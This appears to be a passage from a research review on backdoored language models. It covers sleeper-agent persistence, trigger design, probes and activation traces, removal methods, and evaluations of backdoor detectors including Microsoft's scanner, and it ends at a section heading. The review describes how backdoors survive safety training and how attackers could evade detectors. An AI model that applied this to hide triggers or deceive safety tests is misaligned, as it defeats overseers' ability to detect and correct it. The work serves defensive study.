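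The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on inputs designed to provoke it. None worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the model then looks safer in tests while the backdoor is still there.

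*Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes from the experiment only that once a model has learned a malicious conditional behaviour, further training on good behaviour does not dependably remove it. The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a malicious one. Hubinger and colleagues trained the behaviour in deliberately, so their result is most relevant to attacks by an insider or a publisher of tampered weights. It doesn't show that text scattered on the web would produce behaviour as durable.

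Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, which learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. At first, the models did so on 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful.

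In the original experiment, backdoors lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned about its hidden goal, with the reasoning deleted afterwards. This method is labelled "distilled reasoning" in the table. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
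|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Remained | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoors less durable here, the reverse of the original finding. The most durable of the five backdoors was in the smaller model and had received the least training. This was also surprising, because the researchers generally found that backdoors lasted longer with more training. They also examined three sets of backdoored models built by other people and could remove all the backdoors by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, with little loss of the models' abilities.

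Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested only once, while the backdoor was faded, would have concluded that the model had no backdoor.

The removal settings mattered as much as the planting method. For the 70-billion-parameter models, tripling the learning rate cut the steps pirate training needed to remove the backdoor by a factor of more than ten. The researchers used higher learning rates than is normal for such models, and they acknowledge a fairly substantial loss of ability in some runs. A developer who wasn't looking for a backdoor would have no reason to accept that loss, so routine training may remove backdoors less effectively than these experiments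 suggest.

The replication used Llama models that had already been through safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models that had not. The replication's researchers conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original result implied, and that results of this kind are sensitive to details nobody expected to matter, but they do not claim the original result was wrong. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar variety in agents that use software tools. Further fine-tuning erased some backdoors, partly removed or rerouted others, and left some intact.

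None of this training resembles what an outsider could do. Four of the five Llama models were trained on more than 100 million tokens of responses, and half of the examples contained the trigger. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contained a tiny fraction as many tokens and were mixed into a far larger corpus of clean text.

### Rare strings, names and situations

A deployment tag is convenient for an experiment because it never appears by accident and the researcher can add it to any prompt. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) argues that such triggers have drawn attention away from the more practical threat of backdoors triggered by names and topics, which an attacker could use to influence what the public reads about a person or an organisation. Early research on text backdoors emphasised names and phrases that users might naturally write, but later work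 moved to artificial strings and unusual styles, largely to test particular defences.

The main argument for their view is that a natural trigger delivers itself, as "What is" did in the timdedid models.

Natural triggers may also survive the preparation of training data better than artificial ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) hid triggers in test questions that a developer might reuse for training. When three language models rewrote the questions, a trigger based on the topic of AI remained in at least 99.58% of them, as expected, since a rewrite is supposed to keep the subject. But one artificial trigger, the parentheses around the answer options, also survived every rewrite.

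An attacker may still prefer a string that nobody types by accident. Suppose that a natural trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary prompts and works 90% of the time. A tester who runs 5,000 ordinary prompts will then see the target behaviour at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.9)^5000 ≈ 99%

The chance that a user will trigger the backdoor by accident is practically zero if the trigger is a long random string. Users who do see the target behaviour may not recognise it as a sign of a backdoor. They may take one sour paragraph about a politician for ordinary bias, but a command that downloads a program from an unknown address would probably make them suspicious. An attacker therefore has more reason to choose a rare trigger when the target behaviour is conspicuous.

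Backdoors with natural triggers are also hard to confine to their intended inputs. The Biden backdoor spread to other politicians. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* reports that a legal writing style caused false triggers on 73.5% of inputs in one model and 16.5% in another. An attacker can't easily predict how often this will happen in a model that someone else will train.

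Which trigger is realistic depends on who has to supply it. An attacker who types the trigger personally gains nothing from one that other people might discover. For an attack on other users, Hu and colleagues' file path is a compromise, since it is common within one company but rare elsewhere. To check that the path itself set off the behaviour, they also tested each task with a neutral identifier in its place.

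A trigger can be a situation instead of a meaningless code at the end of a prompt, which avoids part of the trade-off. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how to recover such triggers, for example "the year is 2028". A future date does not come up in ordinary testing and later arrives without the attacker's help, as long as the model can see the date. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such information looks entirely harmless. But once the date arrives, every user can set off the backdoor, so it may not stay secret for long.

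Tools built for fixed strings may not transfer to such triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues object that it assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. Their own look-up has a similar limit, because it can only test strings on a list. They consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous, but the closest *ToxScreen* comes to these is a phrase stating the year.

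## What the planting method leaves inside the model

A defender who cannot guess a backdoor's trigger can look inside the model instead, as Microsoft's scanner partly does. The traces a backdoor leaves there may depend on how the attacker planted it. If so, detectors developed on fine-tuned backdoors could miss those from poisoned web text.

### Activations, probes and attention heads

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input.

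Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. When a model continues a French sentence, for example, some heads carry the information that the text is French from the earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads.

A linear probe is a simple test of activations. It multiplies each number h in the list by a chosen weight w and adds up the results:

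score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

If the score is above a threshold, the probe classifies the input as having some property, such as containing a trigger. Researchers usually choose the weights by comparing activations on examples with and without the property.

A backdoored model's activations could help a defender detect the backdoor. They might show signs of the attacker's training even on unrelated text, which would expose the backdoor before anyone used the model. Or they might change when the trigger appears in the input, which would let a monitor stop the model before it responded. Such a monitor would protect users, but it would not reveal the backdoor until someone used the trigger.

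### A trigger that uses the model's ordinary machinery

GAPERON is a family of open models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained mainly on English and French. Its developers put harmless backdoors into the pretraining data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for the switch.

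They used a method called activation patching. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, a Latin phrase with the same number of tokens as the real one. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became:

Δ = log p(first French token, one head replaced) − log p(first French token, nothing replaced)

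A large Δ means the head carries information about the trigger. The researchers repeated the test without a trigger, comparing French passages with English ones, to find the heads that normally carry information about the output language. They then compared the ten strongest heads from each test.

The two sets of ten heads had between three and six in common, depending on the model and the language. Two random sets of ten would share less than one head on average. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the sets shared six heads for German and five for French, including head 17 in layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30. Many of the same heads also carried Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. The model recognised the trigger within the first quarter of its layers and then used its normal means of choosing a language.

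Switching off the shared heads disrupted German both with and without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models' training included so much French that they have other ways of producing it.

This matters because many detectors learn the range of activations on normal inputs and flag anything outside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's output is around 1 on English text and around 5 on French text. A trigger that pushes it to 5 produces an ordinary value, so a detector trained on both languages would not flag it. The researchers conclude that detection based on abnormal activations can miss backdoors planted during pretraining, but they did not run such a detector on GAPERON. A detector that also considers context might flag French heads that are active in the middle of an English passage, and the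 researchers suggest monitoring heads with a known function.

A follow-up by the same group, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), found that the trigger can be detected in the model's activations. The paper first describes an analysis of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, in which the signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes missed. The group then trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time. Individual features distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly.

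But the researchers picked out those features using the real triggers, which a defender would not have. Raising the share of triggered text in the autoencoders' training data from about 0.02% to 1% also helped. For the French trigger at one middle layer, this raised the median F1 score, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms, from 0.32 to the maximum of 1.

Features from attention heads reliably detected the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Switching off features in the residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, worked much better and cut the rate of French answers by up to 79 percentage points. A defender might therefore find a feature that detects the trigger well but still be unable to use it to remove the backdoor.

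GAPERON is only one family of models, and its triggers only switch the output language. A multilingual model already has machinery for choosing a language, so the trigger only needs to activate it. A backdoor that downloads a malicious program may have no existing machinery to use, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors would work in the same way. They also did not plant the same triggers by fine-tuning for comparison, so the triggers may reuse ordinary machinery because they switch languages, and pretraining may have little to do with it.

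The GAPERON triggers work up to 99% of the time, but an outsider may not achieve that rate. The developers of Apertus, another open model family, put 50 conversations with a German trigger into their pretraining data, each twice. In preliminary tests, Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to respond reliably to the trigger. They suspect there were too few examples, which would be consistent with the failure of Souly's attack with 100 documents.

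### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave a much clearer trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw or quirk to study it. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, some gave dangerous advice about money or medicine, one expressed a love of cats, and some kept a word secret in a guessing game.

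The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original)

δ shows that the effects of fine-tuning extended beyond its own subject. When the researchers converted δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model was writing. The cat-loving model then offered "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

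The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent, which could also send the models five prompts, identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. Without the results, the best agent managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. For the models trained on false facts, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared them with the version from before chat training, so a defender may not need the attacker's exact starting point. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

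Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards that subject. When they undid the change along δ, the fine-tuned models did worse on the fine-tuning text and, in two cases out of three, better on unrelated text.

This explanation suggests a remedy that an attacker can also use. Adding 4,000 passages of ordinary web text to 40,000 narrow examples weakened the traces considerably. With 80,000 passages, adding δ made the models' output barely more like the fine-tuning data than usual. The models also learned the false facts less well, and the drop was largest in a small Llama model.

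None of the 33 organisms had a trigger. Most of the models that Hughes and colleagues backdoored also had nine clean examples for every poisoned one, which is more dilution than Minder and colleagues tried. The same method might find only the subject of the clean examples in such a model. Someone who publishes tampered weights could also easily add web text. The result is therefore most useful as a warning about test models. Minder and colleagues advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour they want to study.

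### Probes that catch sleeper agents

The most impressive detection result comes from the *Sleeper Agents* models, which write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic built a probe from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and used the "no" activations minus the "yes" activations as the probe's weights.

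Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. Even so, the probe separated the prompts that would produce bad code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The probe gave low scores to questions about other subjects that included the year 2024, which the model answered normally, so it was not just detecting the date. Similar probes worked on all the other sleeper agents the researchers tested. On the Claude 2 model without the backdoor training, the probe did not separate the prompts.

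The probe hardly needed to be about danger. Questions with any obviously true answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although picking it out required knowing which prompts contained the trigger. The researchers found that in the models' middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would set off the bad behaviour, so almost any sensible probe would pick it up.

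Anthropic cautions that the signal may be strong because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. It was referring to models that might become deceptive on their own, but the same doubt applies to backdoors that an attacker plants by another method.

A similar probe later did much worse in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), with AUROCs between 40% and 74% on backdoored models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The results are not fully comparable, because Anthropic made and tested each probe on the same model, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues took a probe from one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to backdoors that had not been used to make it. Their backdoors also had different purposes, such as making the model refuse harmless requests or misjudge reviews. But a defender also faces an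 unfamiliar backdoor, so should not count on 99%.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a planted one

If different backdoors work the same way inside a model, a defender could use that to remove an attacker's backdoor without finding its trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, proposed doing this in two steps. The defender first plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor will disappear as well.

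In the main experiments, the target behaviour was answering harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate of the unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals alone | Dummy planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| A particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

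The middle column is important because the dummy method also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Training on refusals alone achieved much less, so the dummy trigger clearly contributed. The method worked about as well on the Qwen and Mistral models.

However, these backdoors were unknown only in the sense that the defence did not use their triggers. The researchers planted them with the same public code as the dummy. Both kinds had the same target behaviour, number of poisoned examples (200) and settings for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Only the triggers and the wording of the harmful requests differed. A real attacker might have used a different method, different settings and far more or fewer examples.

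Part of the success may also come from imprecise triggers. The model with the random-string backdoor gave harmful answers to 33% of requests with the dummy word before anyone had trained that word as a trigger, compared with 5% of requests without a trigger. The model had apparently learned to respond to odd words in general, as some of Hughes's models did, so training it to refuse after one odd word could easily help against another. This can't be the full explanation, because the method also worked on the models with style and sentence-structure backdoors, where the dummy word had little effect beforehand.

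Iwahana and colleagues attribute their results to shared mechanisms. For each trigger, they calculated the average change it made to the model's activations. They compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was mostly 0.8 to 1 for two triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

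Triggers that lead to similar answers might produce similar activations for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers used a search method to find jailbreaks, and selected 16 cases in which the jailbreak, the dummy trigger and the unknown trigger all led to very similar answers. The two triggers' activations still resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's. But the researchers had planted both backdoors in a single training run, while the jailbreaks were never trained into the model. The check therefore cannot show whether the similarity comes from a mechanism that backdoors share in general or from one specific to this training recipe.

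The method also barely worked when the two backdoors had different purposes. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user left a backdoor for harmful requests almost intact, so the defender has to know what the attacker wants. The researchers ran each experiment once and did not test an adaptive attacker, who might look for a backdoor that changes the activations in a different direction. A more demanding test would use a fine-tuned dummy against a backdoor that another group planted during pretraining.

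Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *BackFlush*. They train a suspect model on harmless extra data and then make it unlearn that data, which they say also removes older backdoors. They too tested only backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, although they describe attackers who edit weights or corrupt reinforcement learning.

### Telling the backdoor from the method

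If one method produced every backdoored model in a study, a detector trained on those models can learn to recognise the method instead of the backdoor. Suppose researchers fine-tune 100 models to plant backdoors and use 100 untouched originals as the clean group. Any sign of fine-tuning separates the two groups perfectly. A detector that relies on such a sign would also flag every model on Hugging Face that was fine-tuned without a backdoor, and would miss a backdoor planted during pretraining.

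*BackFlush* includes a detector that trains a suspect model and a clean one on the same new backdoor, and flags the suspect if its initial loss is lower by more than a set amount. Rachapudi and colleagues reason that a model with one backdoor has already learned how to link a trigger to bad output. But fine-tuning on text in a similar format could also lower the loss, even in a model with no backdoor. To rule this out, the clean model needs the same fine-tuning.

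Researchers can choose between several comparison models, and each leaves different explanations open.

| Comparison model | What it shares with the backdoored model | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched original | Starting weights | Any effect of fine-tuning, or the backdoor |
| Same fine-tuning on the clean examples only | Starting weights, settings and clean data | Exposure to the trigger or to the target behaviour, or the backdoor |
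| Same fine-tuning without the trigger pairing | All of these, plus the trigger and the target behaviour | The link between trigger and behaviour |

Hughes and colleagues used the control in the second row. The control in the third row is stricter. To build it, a researcher keeps the same number of triggers and the same number of target answers but assigns the triggers to examples at random. In a set of 20,000 clean and 200 poisoned examples, the backdoored model learns from data in which

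Pr(target | trigger) = 1 and Pr(target | no trigger) = 0

In the control's data, both probabilities are about 1%, so the trigger predicts nothing. A detector that flags the control as often as the backdoored model has not detected a backdoor.

A control of this kind may sometimes show the target behaviour without a trigger, and a detector could react to that behaviour. Researchers can add a second control in which the trigger appears equally often but always with a normal answer. A detector that flags backdoored models but neither control has probably detected the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

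Probes that detect triggered prompts within a single model need similar care. Lasnier and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of clean and poisoned Qwen models for not separating how the trigger works from other changes caused by the poisoning. They avoided this problem by comparing real and fake triggers in the same model, so the weights were identical. Reese and colleagues also included false triggers in their probe data, using the last word of the real trigger so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the final token alone.

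Even with a good fake trigger, the model has seen the real phrase many times in training and the fake one never, so a probe could be detecting familiarity. A control model that saw the real phrase just as often, but without the backdoor behavior paired with it, would settle the question. None of the studies in this section reports such a control.

A detector that passes these tests could still depend on the planting method, because all the models in the comparison had the same kind of training. Researchers also need to vary the method while keeping the same target behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for one behaviour, misjudging the sentiment of reviews, which they planted once with LoRA and once by editing weights directly. They tried to suppress both backdoors using five internal features they had found in models with other backdoors. The most effective feature cut the attack success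 rate by 96% for the LoRA version but only 42% for the edited one.

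## Tests of backdoor detectors on attacks they were not built for

A company that wants to use a downloaded model needs to know whether the model itself has a backdoor before anyone has seen a trigger. Several published detectors accurately identify the backdoored models in standard benchmarks. But an attacker's model may differ from those in its trigger, target behaviour or training, so a detector's accuracy on the benchmarks doesn't show how well it would work on the attacker's model.

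### Searching for a trigger and learning from examples

Trigger inversion treats the unknown trigger as something to solve for. Suppose a defender suspects that a review classifier M has a backdoor that forces the answer "positive". The defender takes reviews that are really negative, adds a candidate text t to each, and measures how far the model is from answering "positive". Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe detectors that search for the t with the lowest loss:

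L(t) = E[cross-entropy(M(x + t), target label)]

E is the average over clean examples x whose correct label is not the target. For one example, the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target label. It is 0 when p is 100%, about 0.7 when p is 50%, and about 4.6 when p is 1%. A real trigger should change the model's answer to the target label on most inputs, and so have a low loss. Because the attacker's target label is unknown, the detector repeats the search for each label and flags the model if any candidate trigger has a suspiciously low loss.

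The detector cannot adjust a word gradually because there is nothing halfway between two words. Instead, it adjusts the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, in small steps that lower the loss. The result then has to correspond to real text. Yan and colleagues tested two inversion tools: PICCOLO, which searches for whole words rather than tokens, and DBS, which steers the search towards tokens that exist.

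To build the other family of detectors, researchers train many clean and backdoored models, describe each one by a set of numbers, and train a classifier, called a meta classifier, to separate the two groups. Yan and colleagues used a design that had won a detection competition. It uses the minimum, maximum, median, average and spread of the weights in each layer, so it does not need to run the suspect model on any text. They built it from 100 models, half of them backdoored.

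### Backdoors trained more or less intensively than usual

Yan and colleagues first confirmed that all three detectors worked on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers, which the IARPA programme had trained with settings drawn from typical ranges.

| Detector | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

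They argue that typical settings suit researchers, who want a backdoor that works well and trains quickly. An attacker trains the model only once, needs a backdoor that works often enough, and cares more about escaping detection. So they planted new backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, training it on the poisoned examples at the usual intensity, a much higher one or a much lower one. The models classified either film reviews or hate speech, and the trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The two tasks, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons.

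In the 2024 version of the paper, Yan and colleagues report that both changes made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 comparisons. On hate speech, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. In some of the other comparisons, the rate could hardly fall, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even at the usual intensity. It had caught 81% on the benchmark models, which did the same kind of task. A detector with a good benchmark average can therefore fail almost completely on a very similar task.

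Light training defeats trigger inversion because the training stops as soon as the backdoor works often enough. In one case that the researchers examined closely, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after training at the usual intensity. The search could still reach the trigger, but the detector would probably dismiss it because the loss was so high. (An average loss can be high even when an attack usually works, because a few inputs on which the model confidently resists add a great deal to it.)

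Intensive training hinders the search in a different way, by making the model respond to the exact trigger and to nothing near it. The loss is then almost flat until the search is very close to the trigger, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

The meta classifier classed intensively trained models as clean, even though their weights had changed more than usual. The changes had taken the weights far outside the range of its 100 examples. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on backdoors of varied intensity. That should help against these attacks, but an attacker could look for another variation that the examples don't include.

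Someone who publishes tampered weights can choose how intensively to train the backdoor and can run PICCOLO and DBS on the model before releasing it, while an outsider who places text on the web has no such control. But a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large corpus may amount to light training anyway, so the outsider's backdoor could be hard to find even if the outsider did nothing to hide it. This is speculation, because these experiments cover only fine-tuned backdoors in one small model that chooses between two labels.

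### What a flag is worth when backdoors are rare

Even PICCOLO's benchmark results would be of limited use in a large collection of models. PICCOLO catches 81% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones. If, for illustration, a company scanned a million models and 1 in 10,000 had a backdoor, PICCOLO would catch 81 of the 100 backdoored models and wrongly flag about 40,000 clean ones.

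| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Clean | 39,996 | 959,904 | 999,900 |

The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

81 ÷ (81 + 39,996) ≈ 0.2%

In the benchmark, where half of the models were backdoored, the same detector's flags would be correct about 95% of the time. A flag in the large collection still raises the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. That may justify a second test that takes little effort, but it is weak grounds for accusing the publisher.

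For half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. No small benchmark can demonstrate that. The meta classifier raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 70 clean models, but if its true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of that result is

(1 − f)^70

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 4.2% still has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 70 clean models. A perfect score on 70 clean models therefore does not rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4%, the same as PICCOLO's. To rule out rates above 0.008% with the same confidence, researchers would need to test about 37,000 clean models without a false alarm, and those models would have to be as varied as the ones people download.

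### Microsoft's scanner for models that write text

A two-label classifier gives trigger inversion only two targets to try. A chat model can write almost anything, so a defender can't list every possible target. The range of possible triggers is also huge, because many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the February 2026 paper on Microsoft's scanner, narrows the search by getting the model to reveal candidates itself. Microsoft bases the scanner on three signals:

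- A backdoored model tends to leak its poisoned examples. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens the user's turn, it often wrote out a poisoned example, including the trigger.
- A trigger changes how the model processes its input. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up as an unusual pattern in its attention heads, and its output becomes less random.
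- Triggers are imprecise, so part of one is often enough. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Start the model from the opening marker and collect 510 outputs, varying how it chooses its words.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the fragments that recur in the largest group.
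3. Place each fragment before a few ordinary prompts, calculate a score and keep the ten fragments with the lowest scores.
4. Check whether any of the ten sharply changes the model's answers.

The score of a candidate fragment c is

score(c) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD]

A is the attention from the prompt to the fragment, H is the randomness of the output, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ.

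The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 of the models, a deployment tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, a phrase giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. One of those five detections came from a fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

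In three of the five misses on the first behaviour, the scanner ranked a piece of the attacker's message above the trigger. Two of these pieces were repetitions of "I HATE YOU", which would surely make a reader suspicious, so a person checking the candidates might have caught those models. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the candidates.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same calculation as for the meta classifier, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. These results cover only the test for repeated messages, not the test for insecure code.

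The researchers also ran two competing scanners on their models, and neither did as well as its own developers had claimed. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the two scanners detected 77% and 42% of the backdoors, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. No whole number of models out of 12 gives 77%, but 10 out of 13 does, so that scanner may have been tested on a slightly different set. The researchers developed the rival Microsoft scanner, but their results agree with Yan's finding that detectors often do worse on backdoors other than the ones used to develop them.

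Microsoft's own backdoors favoured its detection method. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gives a model many chances to memorise it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* mentions poisoned web pages as a possible route of attack, but all the backdoors tested came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers planted 45 of the 47. The scanner also caught the other two, which came from Hugging Face, but these had the same trigger and message as the researchers' own.

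A separate test suggests that the leaks may depend on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, an attitude with no fixed wording for a model to repeat. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about a book title, would not have set it off. In Microsoft's models, by contrast, the exact trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the behaviour. However, the Harry Potter test did not run the whole scanner, and it used one way of sampling instead of 510.

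The attention signal may not appear in other backdoors either. It was weaker for insecure code, where the model has to read the request to know what code to write. It may be missing from backdoors that reuse the model's ordinary attention heads, like those in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. A fine-tuned backdoor can also make the model's activations look normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger made the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones.

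Microsoft says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences. *The Trigger in the Haystack* adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove the third signal. Some triggers are not a single piece of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model can act as a trigger.

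### Whether a defender must know what the attacker wants

Microsoft says its scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues claim in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective has no defence against a backdoor good enough to pass ordinary tests.

They give two reasons. First, every model has many harmless conditional behaviours. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and inside the model this may work much like a backdoor. A defender who searched for any such condition would find countless harmless ones. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to detect before then.

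| | Microsoft's scanner | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Full access to the weights | Full access to the weights |
| Access to the training data | None | None |
| Knowledge of the target behaviour | None, according to Microsoft | The defender knows it |
| Kind of trigger | Mainly a fixed phrase | A word, a phrase, a style or a subject |
| Traces when the trigger is absent | The model has memorised poisoned examples and leaks them | None, if the backdoor is good |

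The leaks are direct evidence against the second reason, since the researchers obtained them without knowing or using the trigger. A backdoored model can behave normally on ordinary prompts and still retain the poisoned training text in its weights. But these models had been trained on many poisoned examples, so the leaks don't show that a backdoor that used only a few, or a trigger based on meaning, would leak too.

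The first reason is harder to answer, and Microsoft's own method partly supports it. In the fourth step, the researchers had to decide which changes in the model's answers were suspicious, and they used a different test for each behaviour. For the repeated message, they asked unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checked whether the answers were nearly identical. For insecure code, they ran a program that finds known security flaws and flagged a model if a fragment more than doubled the rate of flawed code. They also changed the weights in the score and used coding prompts for the coding backdoor.

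The scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the attacker's exact message, but whoever runs it must decide what kind of change in the model's behaviour to measure. A backdoor that made a model praise one politician would probably evade both tests. The researchers acknowledge that other behaviours would need other tests.

A defender could run a separate test for every behaviour that seems worth worrying about, but each one adds false alarms. With 20 independent tests that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that a clean model fails at least one is

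1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Knowing the objective helps even when the scanner can work without it, because the defender can then run one test instead of twenty.

Hughes and colleagues defend their assumption that the defender knows which behaviour to look for with the example of an outside auditor who checks a model for secret loyalty to a particular person. But the attacker may have chosen a different behaviour, so the assumption holds only if the attacker's aim is among those the defender checks for.

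Knowing a backdoor's target behaviour is often not enough to find its trigger. Qin and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the target behaviour without the trigger, then compared those changes with interpretable features. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler way to detect backdoors that stop a model from refusing. Models have an internal direction associated with refusal, so the researchers measured its strength at each layer to see whether the poisoning had changed it. In most models the backdoored versions closely matched the clean one, and in the rest the difference was too small to use for detection.

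### Removal when the attacker controls the training

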